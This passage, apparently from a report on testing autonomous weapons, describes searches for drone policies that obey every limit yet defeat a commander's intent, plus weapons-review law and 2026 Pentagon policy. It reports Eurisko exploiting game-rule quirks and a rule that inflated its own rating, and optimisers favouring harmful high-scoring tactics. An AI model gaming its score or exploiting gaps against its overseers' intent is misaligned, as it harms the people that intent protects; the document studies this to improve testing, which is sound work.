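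The tool scores the mission and safety separately, so a vehicle can keep every safety rule and still fail its mission. *Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios for test and evaluation* (2017) states more generally that a system can fail its assigned mission even when every subsystem meets its requirements and none reports a fault. These safe failures are the closest the APL work comes to actions that obey every limit but do harm, but they also include runs in which the vehicle sensibly turned back. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives the decision to abandon a mission as an example of something that a program cannot easily score and an engineer has to judge.

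That article also shows how much chance can affect a single run. The team ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Across its ten runs, one scenario produced a complete success, a safe run that missed its objective, and a completed mission that broke a safety rule. As the errors grew, the boundaries between outcomes blurred until the whole test area looked like a boundary. Grouping runs by continuous measures, such as the distance to a waypoint, was more reliable than grouping them by pass or fail. For the drones, minutes of hospital power would probably be a better measure than whether the power ever failed.

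APL installed the tool at the Navy's undersea warfare centre at Keyport. According to *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, engineers used it to design field tests and then checked those tests on a real vehicle there.

### Testers for drones and ships

Most automated testers for unmanned aircraft look for broken rules. In *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues (2024) trained a reinforcement-learning tester called AITester on ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot. The tester issues flight commands such as take off, climb and land, and is rewarded when the aircraft breaks any of 48 rules for the autopilot's expected behaviour. In 100 runs it recorded 34,228 violations, compared with 12,574 for random commands. These totals exaggerate the difference because one fault can be counted many times while it lasts.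 When each violation is counted once per flight phase, AITester found 28 and random commands found 19. For the drone mission, a reward like this would steer the tester toward runs that break a limit, which the red team discards.

Testing has since developed quickly, mainly by making each simulation more productive. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) trained a small neural network on simulated flights to predict how close a drone would come to an obstacle. The network screens large numbers of possible tests, and only the most promising go to the full simulator. On average, 42 percent of the chosen tests brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10 percent for the random generator that supplied the training data. The predictions did not transfer well to missions with a different style of flight path.

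*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system, with the tester controlling several other ships. The tester observes only part of the simulator's state, and its reward discourages abrupt turns that real ships would not make. It remained effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system, so a red team might not need to train a new tester after every software update.

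Other recent tools widen the range of conditions. *Dynasto* (2026), which tests driverless cars, takes hostile behaviour that caused one failure and replays it from different starting positions, finding failures that the first search missed. The drone team could do the same with the enemy's radar trick. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tests how small drones switch between flight modes, emergency procedures and human control. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), a program wrote working simulator tests for 46 of 50 suspected flaws in open-source autopilots within three attempts. That figure measures how well the program writes tests, and some of the suspected flaws may not be real.

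These tools look for collisions, close approaches, rule violations and software faults. A red team could use their search methods but would still have to supply the commander's intent.

### What a found trajectory proves

A trajectory from the search proves that this policy, in this simulator and under these conditions, can stay within the limits and still produce a result that the judge condemns. Anyone with the seeds can replay it and see which decision led to the harm. The trajectory doesn't show how likely the harm is in the real world. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that no other failure can be likelier than the most likely one, but the search may not have found that failure, since the method can settle on a less likely one. Many unlikely paths can also add up to a considerable risk.

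The trajectory may also be a product of errors in the simulator. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which one aircraft suddenly dived or climbed toward another. Their simulator left out the early traffic warnings that make pilots less likely to do this, so such cases are even rarer in reality than in the simulation. In another case, they could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. A search that rewards failure is likely to find simulator errors, because it rewards the failures they cause as much as those caused by real weaknesses.

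Running the trajectory in a second, independently built simulator would expose many artefacts, though not those that come from an assumption both simulators share. For the hospital failure, the team can check each link separately. The power company can say whether losing the transformer would cut the northern line. Intelligence officers can judge whether launcher crews would park beside it. On a test range, the team can put a dummy launcher next to a dummy transformer and see whether the drones fire.

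## Automated search for harmful policies inside the limits

A red team can also keep the weather and the enemy unchanged and have a program vary the drones' behaviour, searching for the worst policy that the mission envelope permits. This work needs only a simulator and the list of limits, so it can start before a contractor has delivered any software.

### Setting up the search

In the most direct version, the red team gives each run a harm score h(τ), such as the hours the hospital spends without power, and looks for the policy π with the highest average:

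maximise E[h(τ)] over policies π, subject to τ ∈ A in every run.

The policy must obey the limits in every run. Many methods for training under limits only cap the average of each quantity, so a policy could keep the drones out for seven hours in one run and five in the next. Others subtract a penalty for each breach, so the policy breaks a limit whenever the extra harm outweighs the penalty. Both kinds of method fill the results with ordinary breaches. A cleaner method is to have the simulator block a forbidden action before it takes effect, so that a strike with an estimated 2.1 casualties never launches. Every run then stays inside A, apart from accidents such as a gust that carries a drone out of the box, and the team can discard those runs.

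The weak point is h, because somebody has to specify the harm before the program can maximise it. A second version drops h and maximises the mission score S(τ) under the same limits, working only from the envelope and the scoring rule, as the drone player did in the wargame. People then inspect the resulting policy.

### Ten missiles and three launchers

A small example, with invented figures for an invented mission, shows how the second version works. The score is one point for each radar or launcher destroyed, without the speed bonus. Three launchers stand in the town's narrow streets, each next to one of the hospital's three supplies, and only these three launchers can reach the air corridor. A missile fired at one of them destroys it 90 percent of the time, and a hit also destroys the supply next to it. More than ten others stand in open country, where a missile destroys its target 60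 percent of the time because crews often drive off before it arrives. No target gets a second missile.

If the drones attack k of the launchers beside the supplies, the expected score is 0.9k + 0.6(10 − k), or 6 + 0.3k.

| Attacked beside supplies | Attacked in open country | Expected score | Hospital loses power | Corridor opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.0 | never | never |
| 1 | 9 | 6.3 | never | never |
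| 2 | 8 | 6.6 | never | never |
| 3 | 7 | 6.9 | 73% of runs | 73% of runs |

The search picks the last row, which gains 0.3 of a launcher over the row above. All three missiles hit in 73 percent of runs (0.9³), and the corridor opens only in those runs. Every run therefore defeats the intent in one way or the other. A search that maximised the hospital's hours without power would choose the same three launchers and attack them first.

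If the commander adds a limit of two strikes beside the hospital's supplies and the team reruns the search, the search picks two launchers beside the supplies and eight in open country, for a score of 6.6. The hospital always keeps at least one supply, but the third launcher survives and the corridor never opens.

One policy could serve both halves of the intent. The twelve drones share ten weapons, so at least two are unarmed, and these could circle over the last launcher until its crew is too frightened to switch on the radar. This policy also scores 6.6, so the search does not favor it. The commander could add a limit requiring the circling, but the next rerun would then need to include the relief agency, whose pilots stayed on the ground in the wargame because drones were circling in the corridor. Each rerun shows only the gap that scores best at the time, and how much confidence a series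 of such fixes deserves is a statistical question.

### Keeping many policies instead of one

Quality-diversity search avoids this problem by keeping many policies at once. The red team chooses a few measurements that describe behaviour and divides each into bands, which together form a grid. The program takes a stored policy, alters it slightly, runs it and finds the cell that matches how it behaved. It stores the new policy if the cell is empty or if the new policy beats the one already there. After many thousands of runs, the grid holds the best policy found for each kind of behaviour.

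For the drones, one axis could be the number of supplies destroyed, from 0 to 3, and the other the number of hours the corridor stayed open, from 0 to 6. That makes 28 cells, and an officer can watch 28 recordings in a day or two.

The grid also shows that, in the small case, the best policy that keeps the power on and the corridor open scores 6.6, while the best policy overall scores 6.9. Training drones on that score therefore pushes them toward the blackout. If the first policy had scored higher, ordinary training would tend to avoid the harm, and closing the gap in the limits would be less urgent.

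Somebody still has to choose the axes. On this grid, a policy that flies low over the town and draws enemy fire could share a cell with one that stays high, and the program would discard the low-flying one if it scored lower. Adding axes that describe behaviour without naming any harm, such as average height or time over the town, helps prevent this. The cell for "very low and mostly over the town" would then hold a policy that nobody had asked for, and an officer who watched it might see at once what was wrong.

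### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

An early case of a program exploiting gaps in a rule book is Eurisko, which largely designed the fleet that won a Trillion Credit Squadron tournament in 1981. In these tournaments, players of the science-fiction game Traveller designed fleets of up to 100 warships on a budget of a trillion credits and then fought each other. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered the winning fleet although he had never played the game.

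Lenat's *EURISKO* describes how the program worked. Eurisko started from a conventional fleet of twenty large ships and changed details such as their number, size and weapons. The game's rules screened out illegal fleets before any battle. Eurisko then simulated a fight between two legal fleets, worked out which differences might explain the result, and turned them into rules of thumb for the next design. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the program fought some 10,000 simulated battles before the tournament.

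Most rivals brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about fifty ships and destroyed the whole enemy fleet. The game designers' own computer optimisation had missed this design and concluded that about twenty giant ships were best.

Some of the fleet's strength came from quirks in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first such hit. After a lifeboat survived round after round in one simulated battle, Eurisko also added a tiny, agile ship that almost no enemy could hit. In the final, the opponent surrendered after Lenat pointed out that this ship could hold the line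 alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, and that the battle could restart like this forever.

The organisers banned repairs, among other changes. Eurisko produced a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and won again in 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

Accounts of the two fleets conflict. A later retelling gives the 1981 ships no defences, which contradicts Lenat's 1983 paper. It also says the 1982 fleet sank its own damaged ships to keep its average agility high. Lenat's paper does not mention this trick, but it would fit a draft of the new rules, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), which proposed letting players abandon damaged ships and, in a comment, counting only ships still in the lines toward a fleet's agility. It is unclear whether the organisers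 adopted either idea. If they did, a rule meant to improve the game may have created the next loophole.

It is also unclear how much warning Lenat had. He recalled that the final rules came out only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. But a copy of Housman's draft, dated February 1982, survives among computer files under the initials DBL, apparently Lenat's, so he may have seen some of the proposals earlier.

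Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 percent. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he read the results, deleted bad rules and rewarded good ones. He thought that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The forum thread *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* opens with the suspicion that the win had more to do with the game than with Eurisko, because simulating a lot of battles might have been enough. If so, that would help red teams, because finding gaps in a long rule book would take patience and computing time more than a special program.

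Such a search can also mislead a red team. Lenat admitted that most of Eurisko's discoveries had nothing to do with real ships. The crew trick, for example, depends on a rounding rule that no navy has. As with adaptive stress testing, the team would have to separate such quirks of the simulator from real gaps in the limits.

Eurisko also exploited its own scoring. It rated its rules of thumb by how useful they had been, and one rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that this rule did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable find. He eventually put part of the code where the program could not change it. A red team should likewise keep the intent judge and the harm score where the policy cannot change them.

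### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

Modern reinforcement learning produced a similar surprise in August 2020, in a contest run for DARPA by the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built the Navy's test-planning tool. Eight teams entered software that flew a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun fights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final, largely through aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. Heron's software then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5 to 0.

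The scoring rule goes a long way to explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, set it out. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

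(3000 − d) / 2500.

The formula does not depend on which way the opponent is facing, so a head-on pass does as much damage per second as a chase from behind at the same distance.

Lockheed Martin's software switched between three policies trained on different rewards. Experienced pilots helped design one policy's reward, which encouraged it to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two were rewarded mainly for pointing at the opponent, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. This entry also beat the human pilot 5 to 0, partly with shots from the front.

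Two teams ended up with the same tactic, which suggests that the scoring favoured it. But they did not develop it independently, because the entrants had already fought each other and Lockheed Martin had trained against imitations of its rivals. The tactic also relied partly on the simulator giving the software the exact position and speed of both aircraft. Real sensors are less precise, and a two-degree cone allows only small errors.

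Whether the head-on attacks count as harmful depends on the purpose of the exercise. They were good tactics for winning simulated fights, but would be dangerous in training flights with real aircraft, because two jets would be flying straight at each other. If the Air Force's training rules banned such attacks, they would be a good example of a policy that scores well by doing what a commander would forbid, but DeMay and colleagues mention no such ban. They do warn that rewards built on expert knowledge often encourage unintended behaviour. In this case, though, the policies that learned to attack head-on were the ones trained without the experts' bonus for getting behind the opponent.

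In the trials, Pope and colleagues needed up to a month to train each of the three policies on a machine with 64 processors and eight graphics chips, and up to another week to train the part that switches between them. If a drone policy took that long, a red team with one such machine could rerun its search only a few times a year. To rerun it after every change to the limits, the team would have to use a cruder simulator or adjust an existing policy instead of training a new one.

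They also found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics chips, by about a millionth. The software made 50 decisions a second, so these differences could grow until a win became a loss, and the team had to round the network's inputs and outputs. A red team that finds a harmful policy should therefore record the hardware as well as the simulator's settings, or it may be unable to reproduce the run for the commander.

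### Training rules in the air

DARPA next flew such software in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. In the final month of testing, it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, including nose-to-nose passes in which the two came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from a collision. The safety pilots did not need to take over during the dogfights.

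The Pentagon says the team trained and tested the software on safety requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and on "ethical requirements" that included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. The statement DefenseScoop quotes does not list the training rules, so it is unclear whether they forbid gun attacks from the front. The nose-to-nose passes show only that the tests allowed aircraft to approach each other that way.

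Still, the X-62A work shows how engineers can add norms that a scoring rule left out. Pilots already had training rules, so the team could turn them into requirements and test whether the software complied. A commander's intent for one six-hour mission has no such rule book. Complying with the training rules also wouldn't show that they cover everything a pilot would object to. To check that, the team would have to search for manoeuvres that obey the rules but that experienced pilots would refuse to fly.

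The programme changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Any of those changes could have altered the aircraft's behaviour, so a test of one version may not hold for the next. A gap in the limits remains whichever version is flying, which is a good reason to test the limits separately.

### Programs that write plans

The same question arises when a program writes a plan for people to carry out. CADET, an older US Army planning tool, turns a commander's outline into detailed actions, and its designers deliberately kept it from inventing strategy. Kott and colleagues rejected game theory methods, which work out the best strategy for each side, partly because such methods come up with their own strategy and cannot easily follow the commander's. They rejected another planner partly because they doubted that officers would be comfortable with countermoves whose reasoning they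 could not understand.

The drawback was that CADET could not devise a sophisticated manoeuvre of its own, so it is unlikely to produce anything as strange as Eurisko's fleet, whether useful or harmful. A planner that is free to choose its own strategy needs more checking, because its plans can depart further from what the commander intended.

But even a closely controlled planner can produce a plan that defeats the intent. The planning tool CADET estimates routes, timing, supplies and losses on both sides, which is enough to judge whether a plan is feasible. In tests, an officer using CADET planned much faster than a full staff, with results of comparable quality. Neither the estimates nor the test results show whether a plan would leave a hospital without power. A red team could use such a tool to expand many outlines into full plans within minutes, then pass them all to the intent judge.

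### Does a harmful policy say anything about the real drones?

A contractor could fairly object that the red team's drones black out a hospital because the red team trained them to. The drones that will fly the mission were trained differently and may never behave that way.

The search was a test of the envelope, though the complaint is correct about the drones. If the search finds a policy that blacks out the hospital without breaking a limit, the limits alone do not protect the hospital, and the hospital's safety depends on how well the contractor trained the software. A commander who signs the envelope believing it rules out such an outcome should know this.

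As in the wargame, a harm that emerges when the search maximizes only the mission score is more worrying than one the search was set up to cause, because the contractor may have trained the real drones on a similar score. In the small case, the blackout scored 0.3 points more than the best alternative, so a well-trained drone could learn it without anyone intending that. If the blackout had scored 4 and the best alternative 6.6, the real drones would probably not have learned it, and the gap in the limits would matter mainly if an enemy tampered with the software or an update went wrong.

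The team can then test the real software by placing the launchers beside the three supplies in the simulator, running the contractor's policy and counting the strikes. Adaptive stress testing can vary the details of this initial scenario. If the drones attack all three launchers, both the limits and the software need work. If they spare one, the engineers should find out whether someone wrote in a penalty for hitting power lines or the drones ran out of missiles.

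## Weapons review and acceptance testing in practice

A red team's findings matter only if they reach somebody who can hold back a weapon or change its limits. That could happen at two existing stages before a commander receives the weapon, when lawyers review whether it is lawful and when testers decide whether it works well enough to accept. Both groups usually do this long before anyone writes a mission envelope, and neither is mainly concerned with actions that comply with the limits but cause harm.

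### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) explains that a state may not field a weapon if every use of it would be unlawful, but can field it with restrictions if only some uses would be.

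A "means" of warfare is equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as the Israeli programs that suggest targets to human analysts. A "method" is a general way of using weapons, and Buchan's examples include attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones. A state buying the twelve drones would therefore have to review both the aircraft and the practice of sending them out together. The review would not cover a particular afternoon's flight over a town, because the tactics that troops choose on the day don't count as a method.

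More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties, though both review weapons as a matter of policy. Reviews are usually secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough they are.

The Protocol lets each state decide who reviews its weapons. The reviewer can be a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser, although Buchan doubts that commanders have the technical knowledge to review complex AI. Reviewers check the weapon against all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. Article 36 does not require them to judge whether the weapon is ethical, efficient or good value.

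So nobody conducting such a review is assigned to look for lawful actions that defeat a commander's intent, such as wasting every missile on decoys. A reviewer would have to take the hospital blackout seriously, but only after learning that it could happen.

### Normal use, when behaviour depends on the surroundings

Reviewers examine a weapon's normal or expected use and ignore possible misuse. Without that rule, almost no weapon would pass, since a soldier can murder a prisoner with any rifle. The rule works well for rifles because the bullet goes roughly where the soldier points it. The reviewer can test the rifle on a range and leave decisions about its use to the soldier and the commander.

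The behaviour of an autonomous weapon depends much more on what it encounters. Operators who release the drones over the box for six hours are using them normally, but the drones may black out the hospital if the enemy has parked launchers beside the hospital's power supplies. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss the blackout as misuse. But the reviewer could discover it only with a description of normal use that included the town's power lines and where the enemy tends to park its launchers, and nobody has that when the state is buying the drones.

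Buchan adds several difficulties that come from AI itself. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Gaps in the training data can lead to strange behaviour in unfamiliar places, and a system that keeps learning can change after the tests. An enemy can also alter a school bus so that the software identifies it as a military transport, even when the operators are using the weapon normally.

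Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may restrict the system to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control, or reject it if those restrictions are not enough. A 2006 ICRC guide, which Buchan quotes, recommends attaching conditions to an approval and writing them into the rules of engagement or operating procedures.

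In Buchan's example, an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it is accurate. In practice, the checklist becomes part of the mission envelope, and like any other limit it covers only what somebody thought to test.

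### When a state has to look again

States also have to review a weapon again if it changes enough to count as new. Buchan thinks only a material change counts. Software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to attack the enemy's, but a drone that has merely become lighter does not. The UK defence ministry's published position sounds broader, since any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review.

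Australia goes furthest in its 2024 guide, which, as Buchan quotes it, extends the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life, from inception through acquisition to service. Reviewers can find a weapon generally lawful and add "employment considerations" for commanders. At a 2023 expert meeting in Queensland, some participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know exactly which conditions, command arrangements and threats a review had assumed, so that they could tell whether a new mission called for another review or only for ordinary legal advice.

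This is the most promising arrangement for a red team, because a reviewer who is still involved when the drones are in service can respond to what a search finds. But the reviewer still asks whether the weapon is lawful, so the wasted missiles would again pass review.

Retraining a drone's software is harder to classify as a material or immaterial change than altering its weight, because the drone keeps the same job but may do it differently. Differential adaptive stress testing, which puts two versions through the same disturbances, could give the lawyers evidence. If the new version cuts power to the hospital and the old one doesn't, the change would be hard to call immaterial.

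### Testing under Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It addresses the red team's concern more directly than Article 36 does, because its standards refer repeatedly to commanders' intentions.

The directive requires software checks and realistic trials for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.) Testers must establish that the weapon works as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, so they have good reason to try decoys, or launchers parked beside transformers. The testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest the directive comes to requiring a search for harms that nobody foresaw.

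The directive sets no minimum number of runs and no rule for deciding when a search has been long enough. Further standards determine how to search and for how long. The directive divides the work of setting them among the under secretary for research, the director of operational testing, and the chief digital and AI officer, who issues guidance on testing AI in weapons.

A weapon must also complete its engagements within limits of time, area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. At acceptance there is no mission yet and no intent paragraph, so the tester can check only whether the weapon stays within whatever time and area an operator enters. In the terms used for the drones, such a test shows that trajectories stay in A, the set that breaks no limit, but gives no information about H, the set that defeats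 the intent.

The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" is more useful. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The table applies the definition to harms from the fictional drone mission.

| What the drones do | Is it an unintended engagement? |
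|---|---|
| Destroy three launchers and black out the hospital | Probably, if the loss of power counts as collateral damage |
| Fire all ten missiles at decoys | Probably, because the commander wanted real launchers hit |
| Fly low and draw enemy fire onto the hospital | No, because the drones use no force |
| Circle in the air corridor until relief pilots stay away | No, because the drones use no force |

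The directive also uses a wider term, "failure", which includes any inability to perform as intended. But it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. A tester could count the closed corridor as a missed objective, but only if the test included a corridor. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, though they might frighten relief pilots just as much.

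### Senior review, exemptions and retesting

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it before fielding.

Before development, reviewers verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets, consistent with the commander's intent. Before fielding, they verify that a legal review is complete and examine the test results. They also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found later, which is needed because some faults will get past the tests.

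Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment;
- similar weapons that protect deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

A Patriot battery used today as one was in March 2003 would probably qualify as defending a base, because the crew could intervene and the battery was firing at what it had classified as a missile. Senior officials would therefore not have to review the kind of weapon involved in the best-documented case of a compliant but harmful action, though testers and lawyers would. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements.

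The retesting rules are fairly demanding. After a software change, testers check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible, and look for new operating states. If the change affects how the software moves between states, they may have to repeat whole-system trials. Senior officials review the system again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

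However, an update can create a harmful action without weakening any safety feature. In the earlier example with ten missiles, the drones had a 90 percent chance of hitting each launcher beside the hospital's supplies and a 60 percent chance of hitting one in open country. Suppose the chance beside the supplies was only 50 percent before a software update. The highest-scoring plan before the update left those launchers alone, but the highest-scoring plan after it attacks all three. A tester would record the higher accuracy as an improvement, even though it put the hospital at risk.

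A change to the mission's rules can do the same. The standby order that contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 changed how soldiers used Patriot but not its software. The directive requires officials to monitor changes in a weapon's use, so they could treat such an order as a reason to retest. But a unit at war that rewrites a procedure within days is unlikely to wait for the result.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

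On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of the directive. The update was therefore due around 3 September, but three months later there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued it.

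According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order requires the new directive to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Respect for the chain of command would stop a drone from acting on the wrong person's orders, but it would not help the hospital, where the drones act on orders from the right person.

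Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition of an unintended engagement matters most to a red team. If the update removed the commander's intent from that definition, testers would have much less reason to look for harm that a system could do while obeying every limit.

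### What ten AI projects reported

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare review of how the Pentagon applies its AI guidelines. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI across the department. Since 2021, these projects have been supposed to follow six "Responsible AI" tenets, which mainly concern oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies.

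According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the survey covered ten parts of the department and ten selected projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the survey responses.

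| Answer | Officials, out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks of using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 |

Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the broadcaster that some projects were at an early stage, so "don't know" may be a fair answer. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding.

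Ten projects are less than 3 percent of 378, and GAO did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent. The officials were also describing their own projects. None of their answers shows whether anyone looked for harmful actions within the limits. The answers about operational risks are the most relevant, but the four officials who reported no such risks may have worked with teams that searched carefully or not at all.

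GAO's administrative findings are firmer because they are counts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were incomplete in April. A council for sharing problems between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The division's tasks include testing and monitoring, so its staff are among those who could teach project teams how to search.

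The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but KJZZ found that it had not done so by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment".

### Ten days for a legal review

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 applies that priority to legal reviews of weapons that bring down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete these reviews within ten days of receiving the required information. The Pentagon's announcement, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, gives the deadline as "generally within 10 days", which leaves some room for hard cases.

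The ten-day target for legal review doesn't rule out a proper search, because the ten days start only when the lawyers have what they need. A contractor could finish the search beforehand, and the lawyers could insist on seeing the results. A search that began after the file arrived would be much harder to fit in. Koren and colleagues needed ten hours to find one failure in an industrial driving simulator, which would fit within the ten days. But Pope and colleagues needed up to a month to train one air combat policy, so a red team with similar equipment could not train a worst-case policy in time.

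The pressure on reviewers may matter more than the number of days. An official who refuses a request to use counter-drone equipment must send a signed explanation to the task force in charge of the effort. If an authority hasn't acted after 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must treat delay as an operational risk. A reviewer who refuses over a vague worry about an untested combination of events would have to defend that worry in writing against a commander who says drones are overhead now.

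The commander may well be right. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over US bases, and a jammer can't stop them while it awaits approval. The memo does not change the rules for operating these systems or permit anyone to break the law.

The memo also promotes the reuse of approvals. According to ExecutiveGov, a service may not repeat a safety review of a system already reviewed for the same use, unless a "material change" has introduced a new danger. This avoids a lot of duplicate work and is sensible for equipment faults, but it is riskier for harms that depend on location. For example, the Patriot criteria that led to the loss of the Tornado would not have endangered friendly aircrew where no friendly aircraft flew. Readers of the memo could disagree about whether a new flight route counts as a "material change".

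In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of through a deputy general counsel. The task force, which has to speed up deployment, therefore also handles the reviews on their way to the general counsel.

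### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Once reviewers approve a weapon, commanders use it under the military's targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that a new chapter describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that humans currently initiate those actions, and that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

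A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the chapter if the chapter describes the future and the official was describing the present. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and already allows weapons that choose their own targets.

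If the change comes, more will depend on the mission envelope. A person who starts each attack can notice that the next launcher stands beside the last working power line, while a person who monitors a machine has to notice it in time to interrupt. The doctrine refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm. The latest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check whether the new one makes anybody responsible for searching an envelope before launch for permitted actions that would defeat the commander's intent.

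### Reviewing the weapon and reviewing the mission

These practices mostly examine a weapon and the general way of using it. A weapons review looks for conditions under which people can use the weapon lawfully, and succeeds if it finds any. A mission review must consider everything the weapon might do inside one particular envelope. For the drones, that means determining whether runs in A ∩ H are impossible or at least very unlikely.

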